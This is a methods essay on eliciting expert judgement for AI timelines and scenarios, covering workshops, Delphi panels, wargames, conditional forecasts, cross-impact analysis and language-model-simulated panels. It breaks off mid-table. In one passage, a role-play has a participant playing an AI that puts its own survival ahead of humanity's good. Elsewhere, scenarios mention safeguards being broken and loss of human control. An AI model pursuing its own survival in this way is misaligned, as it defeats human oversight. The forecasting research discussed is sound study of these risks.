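| Ana's scenario has come true through | Ben's median | Chloe's median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2034 | 2060 | 26 years |
| 1. AI completes month-long software projects (2027) | 2034 | 2058 | 24 years |
| 2. AI does most of the research at an AI company (2029) | 2032 | 2055 | 23 years |
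| 3. AI progress becomes ten times faster (2030) | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
| 4. AI equals the best humans at every cognitive task (2031) | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

The table shows that nearly all of Ben and Chloe's disagreement about AI lies between stages 2 and 3. Chloe can accept that AI will do the research without expecting much faster progress. When Ben asks why, she might say that researchers need chips for their experiments, and that new chip factories take years to build. Ana left out this precondition, so she can add it or explain why progress could speed up without it.

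Ben's median didn't move at stage 1, perhaps because he was already almost certain that the stage would happen, or perhaps because he thinks it has no bearing on superintelligence. Organisers can find out which by also asking each reader how likely the stage is. A stage that a reader finds unlikely, and that would move their date a lot, deserves the most discussion.

The groups also estimated, in the same way, the chance that humanity would lose control of its future and the chance that things would go well. These estimates can help identify events that affect how the story ends but have little effect on when. For example, a treaty between governments at stage 3 might double a reader's estimate of the chance of a good future without changing their date.

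### What the participants valued

Of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey, nearly all thought the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the main benefit was getting people to do something they had been meaning to do anyway. Six participants agreed to share their scenarios publicly, three of them anonymously, so outsiders can read only a self-selected sample of at most about a quarter of what the group produced.

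Romeo Dean and a colleague then ran a modified version for a student group. After two hours of reading and discussion, the students spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organisers dropped the earlier version's estimates about other participants' scenarios, and thought this improved the session. They also asked the students to forecast results for 31 January 2025 on seven benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. These included tests of answering hard science questions, repairing software and using websites.

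Seven benchmark forecasts were too many for the time available. The organisers said afterwards that they would have kept about three (the science questions, the software repairs and a ranking of chatbots by users' votes) or given people much longer. Benchmark forecasts are easier to check than scenario stages, because anyone can look up the score on the day. But a timeline writer learns little from them unless the participants also say what a score would mean for the story. Three forecasts, each tied to a stage, would probably be more useful than seven with no link to the stages.

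In a comment on the 2023 conversation, Kokotajlo said that recent versions of the workshop had focused mostly on writing because participants had found the discussion less valuable. A simplified version followed in late 2024. *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, a template for this kind of session, allows 35 minutes for the period up to the first AGI and 40 for what happens next. Participants are asked for a "genuine best guess" and told not to try to entertain anyone or prove a point. The prompts include who builds AGI first, how far behind the others are, and whether anyone steals it. These questions are good for finding branching points, but the task is to describe how AGI is "eventually created in year X", which leaves little room for a participant who doubts that anyone will ever create it.

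The feedback is good evidence of what participants enjoy, but weaker evidence of what improves a timeline. People can write a scenario without a workshop. *A 2032 takeoff story* took three days to write, and its writer found the exercise extremely useful and slightly changed their views after looking into some of the details. A group can also compare stories, and the stage-by-stage questions make that comparison precise. Participants may find these questions tedious even when the person revising the timeline learns a great deal from the answers. It is also unclear how much workshops change participants' forecasts. One commenter who knew of the later workshops said that people found them valuable, but wasn't sure how much they had changed their minds.

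### Cards on a table and silent lists

Some workshops use the Delphi name but drop its main features. *The EUMEPLAT Delphi+ Workshops* (Carpentier and Hroch, 2023) describes four meetings on the future of digital platforms in Europe, with a total of 29 participants. The organisers wanted people with imagination as well as knowledge, and invited science fiction writers, a Roma activist and a TikTok influencer along with academics. Each meeting lasted about three and a half hours. Groups of about three, each with a moderator, had 20 minutes per topic to produce three scenarios and write them on small cards.

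The participants then laid the cards along a large table, from unlikely to likely, and explained the order to each other. Laying them out this way makes people compare scenarios directly, which the RAND panel never had to do, and anyone can see at once if two neighbouring cards seem to be in the wrong order. A writer could use the same method to put events in chronological order.

Less than seven minutes per scenario is enough for a sketch, which is all the organisers asked for, but a timeline with stages and preconditions needs far longer. The format also produces a single ranking per group and doesn't record how far members disagreed. If one person pushed a card towards "likely" and the others didn't object, the final order looks the same as if everyone had agreed. A traditional Delphi survey would have kept the separate answers.

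The nominal group technique, which dates from around 1970, keeps more of them. Participants first write down their ideas in silence. The facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea at a time from each person and listing it where everyone can see, without debate. Next, the group discusses the list to make sure everyone understands it. Finally, each person privately ranks the items, and the facilitator adds up the rankings.

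Suppose a group is listing what could delay the general use of a new vaccine, and a junior logistics manager knows there aren't enough glass vials. In an open discussion, three professors might spend the hour on clinical trials and never hear about the vials. With the silent list, the shortage is on the board before anyone argues. The final ranking still reflects what most people in the room find important, so a correct point that only one person understands can finish last. A timeline writer should therefore keep the full list as well as the ranking.

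### Acting it out

In a role-playing exercise, each participant plays a government, a company or some other actor, and their decisions create the timeline during the game. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also describes, with two playing governments and two playing technology companies.

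Each turn stands for two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. The facilitator then works out all the results together, sometimes by rolling dice. A US presidential election takes place every second turn. If countries sign a treaty to slow AI development, the facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will comply, and usually at least one cheats.

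An expert answering a survey question about what China would do if the United States pulled ahead has to imagine both sides. In a game, someone makes China's decision with incomplete information after seeing what the American team did, and the American team then has to respond. This can reveal branching points that no single author would have thought of, as well as differences between what people recommend and what they do under pressure. Many players knew about AI safety and talked about its importance during the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team the choice to delay releasing the most advanced AI, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

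That result doesn't show that real companies would behave the same way. Players know that the game will end in an hour and that nobody will be hurt, and they may want to see what happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain tends to be another's loss, which encourages racing. Their 43 games provide much less evidence than 43 independent games would, because the same three people facilitated them, helped to design the game, decided what happened when players tried something unexpected, and compared notes between games. The facilitators were encouraged to fill in a report after each game but did so for only 17, so the rest of the evidence comes from other notes and memory.

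The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, runs a similar exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a room of about a dozen people. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. A dice roll set his character's values, and he got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was good for humanity. He pointed out that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans than his. The later stages of such a game are therefore the least realistic, and they are also where a timeline writer most needs help.

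Neither exercise can test every part of a timeline. In Intelligence Rising, the designers decide beforehand which technologies depend on which others, so the players can't discover that the order is wrong. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, AI improves at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, with superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The players' choices can suggest how a president might react to such an AI, but they aren't evidence of when it will arrive. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues write that more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed *AI 2027*. This risks circular reasoning, because the scenario may seem more convincing when players in later games, who start from its assumptions, act out something similar.

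### Loud voices and like-minded groups

In a group of three, one confident person needs to persuade only one other to have a majority. Hearing someone else's number first can also influence people's answers. In the 2023 conversation, Kokotajlo posted his probabilities along with the question, and Cotra gave hers after seeing both of the others'. Her numbers fall between theirs at every stage up to the fourth. She already held a middle position before the exercise, so the others' answers may not have influenced hers, but nobody can now tell. There would be no doubt if all three had written down their full column of answers before anyone revealed theirs.

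Silent writing protects the stories in the same way, if people finish a draft before hearing anyone else's. Organisers can also collect private estimates again at the end and ask each person to write down what changed their mind. Suppose three people first estimate that an event will happen in 2032, 2040 and 2060, and the group's final estimates are 2036, 2038 and 2041. If the person who began at 2060 writes "I hadn't known that the factory is already under construction", the timeline's writer has a new fact to check. If that person gives no reason, it is safest to keep 2060 on record.

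Anonymity is harder to restore. Carpentier and Hroch removed names from the quotations they published, which hides a speaker's identity from outside readers but not from the other participants. Some participants in the 2024 AI workshop worked in the industry, and the organisers stated that nobody had used confidential information. The people who knew most about certain steps may therefore have been the least free to describe them. The template lets people submit a scenario without a name, which helps a little, but in a small field readers may still recognise the author from the opinions.

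Careful procedure can't make up for a narrow range of participants. Intelligence Rising spread by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI risk, and five of the 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences, where that interest is especially strong. At least 39 games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Their knowledge made the moves more realistic, but when a plot recurs across games, the cause could be that the players were similar.

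Organisers can bring in people with a different stake in the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop that combined professional forecasters with subject experts. The participants thought meaningful US policy action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but less so if an AI incident happened first. A writer can put this kind of conditional forecast straight into a timeline. Other organisers keep the reviewers separate from the authors. CFG (the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank), for example, asked independent experts for structured feedback on its AI scenarios. For role-playing games, military planners sometimes appoint a "white cell", a group whose only job is to judge the results of the players' moves. That would help with a complaint from one player in an AI Futures Project game, who wished the outcome of a creative plan didn't depend on how quickly the game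 master could improvise.

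## How are branching points found?

Workshop participants can find a branching point by chance, such as when someone interrupts a story to ask why the government does nothing. To search more systematically, organisers can look for disagreement that remains after discussion, list the major uncertainties and combine them, ask for conditional forecasts, or ask how each development would affect the others.

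### Disagreement that doesn't go away

Suppose two panels of eight experts date the same event.

| Panel | Dates | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030, 2034, 2036, 2039, 2041, 2044, 2046, 2050 | 2040 | 2035–2045 |
| B | 2034, 2035, 2035, 2035, 2045, 2045, 2045, 2046 | 2040 | 2035–2045 |

The usual summary is the same for both panels, but panel A has one wide spread of opinion, while nobody on panel B expects the event anywhere near 2040. Panel B may be split over something that happens earlier. Perhaps half its members assume that a government will pay for the work and half assume it won't, much like the crash programmes in the 1964 study. In that case the funding decision is a branching point, and the timeline needs two dates instead of one in the middle. The split could also come from an ambiguous question, so the organisers should ask both halves of panel B what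 they were assuming before adding a branch to the timeline.

An ordinary Delphi survey can hide a split between experts, because the feedback draws their answers towards the median. In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi, a variation for questions that have no single correct answer. Its organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree, and they try to bring out the opposing arguments and the assumptions behind them.

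*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI regulation run in mid-2024. The organisers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part. The panel rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, such as "robust" global AI governance existing by the end of the decade, on five-point scales with space for comments. The organisers let new people join for the second round and did not send back the first round's results in full, because they wanted a wide range of options more than a settled group view. This makes it hard to tell which disagreements would have lasted, especially since only 12 people answered both rounds and the second round asked different questions.

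The survey found more agreement, or at least neutrality, than Ojanen and colleagues had expected, partly because of how they measured agreement. They called it a high consensus when more than 80 percent of answers fell on two neighbouring points of the scale. When they asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models in the next few years, 41 percent chose "unlikely" and 41 percent chose the midpoint, which meets that threshold. But a midpoint answer can mean even odds, no opinion or "it depends", and anyone looking for branching points would want to follow up on the "it depends" answers.

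One of the most divided items was the importance of international agreements as a way to cooperate on AI. The five points on the scale, from least to most important, received 1, 4, 3, 5 and 6 answers. Two opposing camps would produce a dip in the middle, but the midpoint received only one answer fewer than the point below it, and a panel of 19 is too small for the shape of the answers to show much.

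The comments revealed a clearer division, which the scores alone did not show. Panelists scored the size of AI's risks similarly, but some were thinking of harm to society in the next few years and others of a long-term threat to human survival.

Asking the experts to rate both desirability and likelihood was also useful. In the first round, 86 percent of the panel thought strong global governance desirable, but only 28 percent thought it likely. When most experts want something but few expect it, there is probably a specific obstacle, and the organisers can ask what would remove it. The panel's composition limits what this can reveal, though, because a camp with no members on the panel can't show up as a cluster. In the second round, 80 percent opposed continued reliance on self-regulation by industry, but only one of the 19 respondents came from industry.

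With larger panels, researchers can use cluster analysis to group similar items. In the hierarchical version, every item starts as its own group, and a computer repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until the researcher decides to stop.

Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck (2020), in *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study*, describe using this method to build scenarios for door-to-door air travel in 2035. Their panel (43 members in the first round, 38 in the second) rated 17 statements from 1 to 7 for probability, impact and desirability. The panel agreed closely on seven of them, with an interquartile range of one point or less. The researchers grouped those seven by their average ratings and wrote a scenario from each group.

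| Scenario | Statements | Probability | Impact | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised travel | 4 | 6.04 | 5.81 | 5.46 |
| Integrated travel | 2 | 6.29 | 6.08 | 5.97 |
| The game changer | 1 | 4.53 | 5.11 | 4.18 |

If the three ratings are treated as coordinates, personalised and integrated travel are only 0.6 points apart, while the game changer is 2.1 points from personalised travel. Schmalz and colleagues acknowledge that personalised and integrated travel could both happen. An airline could tailor journeys to each passenger and also form partnerships with railways. The clusters therefore separate what the panel expected from what it doubted, but they don't identify branching points.

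The researchers left the ten disputed statements out of the scenarios, although they considered them valuable and discussed them separately. Someone looking for branching points would keep the disputed statements and cluster the experts instead. Suppose the same 12 experts expect high fuel taxes, more night trains and fewer short flights, while another 15 expect none of these. The organisers can ask each group which event would make it switch to the other group's picture of 2035. They should also check that the gap between the groups is real, since clustering software can divide even a smooth spread of opinion into groups.

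The panel answered in 2018, and none of the three scenarios included COVID-19, which by September 2020 had cut passenger demand for European airlines by more than 80 percent from a year earlier. Looking for branching points where experts disagree will miss any that none of the experts has thought of.

### Combining the big uncertainties

CFG, the think tank that had independent experts review its AI scenarios, began by choosing 25 uncertainties that could change major decisions about AI. It then removed those it thought mainly drove the others or followed from them, which left nine. These include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether anyone can download a very powerful model, whether the United States and China are in an all-out race, and whether at least 20 countries and regions have agreed to binding limits.

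Each of the nine has a yes-or-no answer, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. Planners call this kind of grid a morphological analysis. The team looked for pairs and triples of answers that it could exclude, and lists four:

| Excluded combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| A US–China arms race without automated AI research | Governments would not make AI a security priority without very rapid gains |
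| A developer with a clear lead, and a narrow US lead over China, but no treaty | The two leads conflict |
| No automated research, and no reliable way to give AI its developer's goals | AI's goals matter less if AI stays fairly weak |
| Powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse | Scenarios with misuse are more useful to policymakers |

The exclusions about AI's goals and about misuse were based on what policymakers need to read rather than on what could happen. CFG says it left out a future with downloadable models and no misuse "not because it is unlikely". A future missing from the scenarios may therefore still be possible.

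CFG also made two mistakes in writing its rules. It defines a narrow American lead as less than a year but describes it in the rule as at least a year, which would remove the conflict. The code for the rule on downloadable models also excludes the cases with misuse, which CFG wanted to keep. Such mistakes are easy to make with ones and zeros, but a reviewer could catch them by turning each excluded combination back into a sentence.

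Applied literally, the four rules remove 302 combinations and leave 210. The team reached its ten or so storylines by grouping similar combinations and deciding which ones it had to include, so much of the selection depended on judgement, even though the grid looks mechanical.

The arms-race rule comes closest to assuming an order of events, because its stated reason treats automated research as a precondition for the race. But the United States and China might each begin a huge AI project because they expect research to become automated, and the projects might then bring that about. CFG defines the race by the launch of such projects, so its definition allows the race to come first. The grid has no dates, and the rule excludes only futures where the race happens and research is never automated. A writer introduces the assumption about order when turning the combination into a story. Before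 doing so, the writer should ask experts whether the race could come first, and could record the answer in a precedence graph, a diagram showing which events must come before others.

The CFG team wrote its scenarios year by year and found that several began in the same way, so it gave these the same opening, up to a distinctive event that separated them. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI progress slows during 2026. Early in 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt to revive progress by training a model with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending the result is disappointing, investors flee, and AI becomes a cheap and ordinary tool. In the other the model works, and by 2028 hackers are using freely available AI to attack shops and local governments.

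The second ending depends on several events besides the training run that looks like the branching point. Rival companies learn how FrontierAI did it, and one of them, OmniAI, publishes a model that is just as good. Governments decide not to intervene, and in December 2027 a group of researchers breaks the model's safeguards. If OmniAI had kept its model private, FrontierAI's success might have led to a much calmer ending. Writers can find hidden branching points like this by taking each step of a finished branch and asking whether the ending would still happen if that step went the other way.

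One branching point came from the reviewers, a group of 20 people from universities, civil society and government. In its first draft, CFG assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Some reviewers suggested that governments might act more cautiously, leading to a long stand-off in a divided world. The team thought the difference mattered for policy, so it wrote both endings. This was better than compromising on something like a limited war, which would have represented nobody's view.

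The feedback shows that informed people found both endings believable, but not that the two are equally likely. CFG chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the reviewers, so if the same fork appears in CFG's scenarios and in *AI 2027*, it may have come from the same people both times.

### What would change a forecast

Conditional forecasts can be used to score each candidate branching point. Suppose a forecaster gives a final outcome a probability of 0.20 and is considering two events that might happen before it.

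| | Event X | Event Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the outcome if the event happens | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the outcome if it doesn't | 0.071 | 0.186 |
| Expected movement of the forecast | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the two conditional forecasts have to average out at 0.20. For event X, the sum is (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.50) / 0.70 = 0.071. The expected movement is the size of each possible change in the forecast, multiplied by the chance of that change:

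X: 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.129 = 0.18

Y: 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.014 = 0.03

Event Y would be a much bigger shock, but the forecaster thinks it is very unlikely. Half of X's score comes from the possibility that X doesn't happen. That branch is easy to forget because nothing dramatic happens in it. A planner who wants to prevent the outcome may still need a scenario about Y.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a type of interview to find branching points. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on varied questions. The interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event that was at least 10 percent likely to happen by a certain year, such as 2030, and would raise that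 probability a lot. Next, they asked the person to suppose that this event had happened and to name another for a later year. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events and how much each would change the forecast.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters for their conditional forecasts. They scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about the final outcome that its answer was expected to remove. A question whose answer would settle the matter would score 100 percent, while event X above would score about 22 percent and event Y about 5 percent. The measure suits rare outcomes because a rise in the forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as important, even though it is less than one percentage point.

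On average, the interview questions about events up to 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3 percent, compared with 0.28 percent for the best popular question. Even the most informative question would remove only about a sixteenth of the superforecasters' uncertainty, by their own estimates, so their forecasts don't depend on any single branching point.

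These results come from only eight forecasters, who were relatively sceptical about the danger. McCaslin and colleagues also found that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, and regretted not asking them how probable each event was, since an event can't be scored without that estimate.

An event can change a forecast without being a branching point, just as a falling barometer signals a storm without causing it. The interviewers accepted both signs and causes. One question was about AI systems that, for example, freeze many people's assets or keep them from voting. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened by 2030 than if it didn't. One reader found this surprising because such a shock might also frighten governments into acting.

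In reply, the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in another of its projects, a group with many of the same members had lowered their estimates when asked to suppose a series of accidents with many deaths. Such an event is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also prompt people to make AI safer. Organisers can try to separate these two effects by asking what the forecast would be if somebody had prevented the event at the last minute. If the forecast would stay high, the expert sees the event mainly as evidence of danger.

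Conditional forecasts can also show why two people disagree. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of somebody else's tree and filling in your own probabilities. The two people may then find that they agree on which events matter and differ only on how likely they are.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, which tests what AI systems can do, compared eight experts on AI forecasting with ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

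| Supposition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The supposition shrinks the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI could compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. AI beating people at day-long research tasks would be a poor branching point, because many in both groups already expected it by 2027 and so both groups thought they would learn little from it.

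Nearly all the convergence came from the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly moved, perhaps because they expected AI to manage the projects anyway, or because they doubted that this would be enough to triple the pace. Some experts may also have changed their answers in opposite directions, which would not show in the median. METR warns that some of the group figures are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more.

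The groups disagreed far more about what faster progress would do to the world. For extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median estimates were above 18 percent and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed progress had become three or even ten times faster, but the gap did not close. The main branching point between their forecasts must therefore come after the acceleration.

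The experts and superforecasters gave written reasons that suggest possible branching points. The experts generally assumed that such fast progress meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. Many superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent sudden changes in energy use. A follow-up survey could ask everyone to suppose that AGI exists, and then ask separately whether anyone could build power stations fast enough.

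### How developments push one another

In the 1964 study, the experts dated each event without considering the others. Gordon, one of the study's two organisers, and Hayward published a remedy in 1968, the cross-impact matrix. It lists the same events down the side and along the top, each with a starting probability. In each cell, experts enter how much the event at the side, if it happened, would raise or lower the probability of the event at the top.

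A computer then picks an event at random, decides by chance whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and continues until it has settled every event. After many runs, it counts how often each event happened. A writer can then change one event's starting probability and repeat the runs. If many other events become more or less common, the changed event is a good candidate for a branching point.

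The later cross-impact balance method, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, uses simple scores instead of probabilities. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, set out its rules and use a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Here is a small invented example about electric cars:

| If this is the case | Strong government support | Dense charging network | Many electric cars |
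|---|---|---|---|
| Weak government support | – | −2 | −1 |
| Strong government support | – | +2 | +1 |
| Sparse charging network | 0 | – | −2 |
| Dense charging network | 0 | – | +2 |
| Few electric cars | −1 | −1 | – |
| Many electric cars | +1 | +1 | – |

To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each column receives from the other two developments. A positive total favours the state named at the top of the column, and a negative total favours its opposite. A scenario is consistent if every development is in the state that its total favours.

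A scenario with strong support, a sparse network and few electric cars fails, because support scores 0 − 1 = −1 and so should be weak. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass. One has strong support, a dense network and many electric cars, and the other has weak support, a sparse network and few electric cars.

The table can also show what might move the country from one stable future to the other. Suppose everything is at the low end, and the government then commits to strong support whatever happens. The charging network now gets 2 − 1 = +1, so it becomes dense. Electric cars then get 1 + 2 = +3, so they become common. The commitment is a branching point, and the scores suggest that chargers will spread before cars do. However, the table doesn't show how long each step takes, so the change could take three years or thirty.

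A scenario that passes the consistency test isn't necessarily likely, and Ross and Ross warn that it can still make an incoherent story. The method also needs many judgements. Their study of Germany's energy transition used 15 developments with three states each, which allows more than 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores, more than most experts would be willing to give.

### Panels simulated by language models

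Ross and Ross used one language model to simulate five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the world outside Germany. The simulated experts debated each item, then the model recorded an agreed score and a level of confidence. A computer used these to generate 10,000 possible paths from 2025 to 2050, varying the scores randomly, and more widely where confidence was low. The language model then simulated ten stakeholders, such as industry and consumers, who chose one path.

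Anyone can look up the reason for a score in the transcripts, which total more than 250,000 words. This is rarely possible with a human workshop. Ross and Ross present the study as a demonstration and did not give the same task to human experts. They also told the simulated stakeholders to prefer paths that reached net-zero emissions by 2050, so the choice of such a path is weak evidence about Germany's prospects.

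Other researchers have simulated the Delphi survey with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses models to play both the panelists and the mediator, and gives each panelist a different persona to diversify the panel. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes a similar survey on the future of generative AI. The researchers gave one small model, GPT-4o mini, personas with randomly chosen nationalities, educations and careers, and ran five rounds. They repeated the whole survey three times to see whether the results were similar. Similar results would show that the method is stable, but the predictions could still be wrong.

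That survey was also badly designed for finding branching points. After each round, the system wrote new questions based on the average answers and ignored how much the simulated experts had disagreed. These experts were all the same model in different roles, so they shared its knowledge and its blind spots. Two clusters of answers from such a panel might reflect only the roles the researchers wrote.

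*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) tested how closely Google's Gemini could match the conclusions of six past expert studies when given only the evidence that existed before each one. Gemini reached the same general conclusion as the experts on 84 percent of 32 items. The differences tended to come where the research was changing at the time. That makes them understandable, but it limits the model's use for finding branching points, which are most likely to be in those areas. The comparison also treated agreement with the consensus as success, although a branching point often begins as a minority view.

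In *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, Mueller, Thoring and colleagues (2024) tried, among other things, to make ChatGPT imitate a particular expert. They found it could add new perspectives to a human panel but couldn't replace individual members. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result may no longer hold for general knowledge. It is more likely to hold for things nobody has written down, such as a factory manager's private doubts about a supplier.

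A more modest use is to have a model suggest forks and let people judge them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tests prompts for this. One has the model imagine the different forecasts that copies of itself would make, then name the questions that explain the differences. McCaslin and colleagues also suggested using language models to write or filter questions, since their interviews had taken so much work. Experts could then give conditional forecasts for a list of ten candidates, and a bad suggestion would take up only a few minutes of their time.

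### Forks to decide and forks to watch

People can choose the outcome of only some branching points. In CFG's Plateau scenario, FrontierAI can decide whether to start its training run, but not whether the model will work. OmniAI can decide whether to publish its own model. Which outcomes a reader can choose also depends on who they are. A town council has no say over what OmniAI publishes, but it can protect its computers before the attacks begin.

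The method in Ross and Ross's study ignores this distinction. In the path that their simulated stakeholders chose, German climate policy becomes strict in 2045 because of a random draw, since the model treats policy as something that changes by chance between periods. This is reasonable for an investor, who can't control what the government does, but for a minister it leaves the most important choice to chance. Two runs of the analysis, one with strict policy from the start and one without, would be more useful to the minister.

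The questions to ask about a fork depend on whether anybody controls its outcome. If nobody does, the organisers should ask how likely each result is, when people will know, and what the earliest sign would be. If somebody does, the organisers should ask experts what would follow from each choice. The experts then don't have to guess which choice that person will make. Having to guess this made the weapons panel's dates less precise in 1964.

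The wording of a question can still mislead. Suppose the organisers ask how likely an AI disaster is if governments sign a safety treaty by 2030. An expert might give a higher figure than without a treaty, because governments would sign only after a frightening accident. That is a sensible forecast but a poor guide for a diplomat deciding whether to sign. The organisers can avoid the problem by first describing the moment of decision. For example, they could say that governments are meeting in 2029 to consider a draft treaty and that there has been no serious accident. They can then ask what happens if the governments sign and what happens if they don't.

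## How is the order of preconditions worked out?

A government can't decide whether to sign a treaty until somebody has drafted one. Most branching points have preconditions like this, so a writer with a list of important events still has to find out which ones depend on others. Dates alone don't show this, because an expert who puts one event in 2030 and another in 2034 may think the second depends on the first, or may just expect the second to take longer.

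### Three meanings of "before"

Suppose a city hopes to run driverless buses. People might say that one event comes "before" another in three different senses.

| Meaning | Example | Question for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Logical requirement | The city opens its first driverless route before its second | Given our definitions, could the later event happen without the earlier one? |
| Causal requirement | Engineers build sensors that work in heavy rain before the buses run all year | If somebody prevented the earlier event, is there any way the later one could still happen? |
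| Expectation only | The buses run in the city centre before they run in the suburbs | Which do you expect first, and how sure are you? |

Organisers can work out the logical requirements themselves from their own definitions. A first bus route comes before a second by definition, so a panel's unanimous agreement on that order provides no evidence about buses.

Judging whether one event causally requires another takes expert knowledge. As with conditional forecasts, it helps to ask what would happen if somebody *prevented* the earlier event, rather than if it just didn't happen, because its absence could be a sign of something else, such as the collapse of the whole industry.

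The difference matters most when an event is late. If the sensors arrive five years late, the year-round service has to wait for them, but if roadworks hold up the city centre, the suburbs can go first. A writer who uses the same arrow for both pairs would delay the suburbs unnecessarily.

Organisers can also use causal requirements to check experts' dates. If a service can't open without a successful road trial, the chance that it has opened by a given year can't be higher than the chance that the trial has succeeded by then. Suppose an expert gives a 40 percent chance of a passenger service by 2032, but only a 30 percent chance of a successful trial by then. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the expert knows a way to open without a trial, and the organisers would want to know which.

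### Working backwards

One way to find requirements is to start from the end state and ask what would have to be in place just before it. The experts then ask the same question about each answer, until they reach things that already exist. For the buses, they might end up with five events:

- A: The bus passes safety tests on a closed track.
- B: Parliament allows trials on public roads.
- C: The bus completes a successful trial on public roads.
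- D: An insurer agrees to cover accidents.
- E: The city opens a passenger service.

The service (E) needs a successful trial (C) and insurance (D). The trial needs a safe bus (A) and a change in the law (B). Suppose the experts think an insurer could agree at any time if the price were high enough. Then D needs nothing else on the list.

Asking "what comes next?" tends to produce a plausible story, while working backwards makes people explain why each step is there. But after an hour of being asked what must happen, people may call a step necessary because they haven't thought of an alternative.

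### How much of the order is left?

With no requirements, five events could happen in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 sequences. The experts have stated four requirements: A before C, B before C, C before E and D before E. Because A and B must both come before C, and C must come before E, A and B must also come before E. That settles six of the ten pairs. The other four (A and B, A and D, B and D, C and D) are still open.

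E needs all the other events, so it comes last. C comes after both A and B, which can be in either order, so there are two ways to arrange those three. D can then go before all three, in either of the gaps between them, or after all three. That makes 2 × 4 = 8 possible sequences:

| A before B | B before A |
|---|---|
| D A B C E | D B A C E |
| A D B C E | B D A C E |
| A B D C E | B A D C E |
| A B C D E | B A C D E |

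By agreeing on four simple requirements, the experts have ruled out 112 of the 120 sequences, or 93 percent. They have also settled the order of six of the ten pairs of events, or 60 percent. Both are correct measures of how much of the order is settled, but a writer could not tell from either one that the insurance deal (D) could still come first, second, third or fourth.

The eight sequences may also not be equally likely. The experts might expect Parliament to take years and the track tests a few months. A writer can use that expectation to choose one of the eight without presenting it as a requirement.

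D is in three of the four open pairs, so the next question should be about D. If insurers say they won't offer cover until they have seen the trial results, C must come before D, and only two sequences remain.

### Asking about every pair

Experts can draw arrows between five events on paper, but they lose track with 30 events, which form 435 pairs. In the early 1970s John Warfield, an American systems engineer, developed interpretive structural modelling, in which a computer displays questions about pairs of items to a group and builds a diagram from the answers. His 1976 book *Societal Systems* describes the method.

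Janes (1992) ran many of these sessions at City University in London. The group first agrees on a list of items, often using the nominal group technique. Janes found that clarifying the wording took about three minutes per item, and suggests checking that somebody who wasn't in the room could understand each one. The group then picks one relation, such as "must come before", to use throughout. The computer shows one question at a time on a large screen, and the group debates it and answers yes or no. The computer then works out what other answers this implies before showing the next question.

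It can draw three kinds of conclusion from transitivity, the rule that if A must precede C and C must precede E, then A must precede E:

| The group says | The computer concludes |
|---|---|
| A must precede C, and C must precede E | A must precede E |
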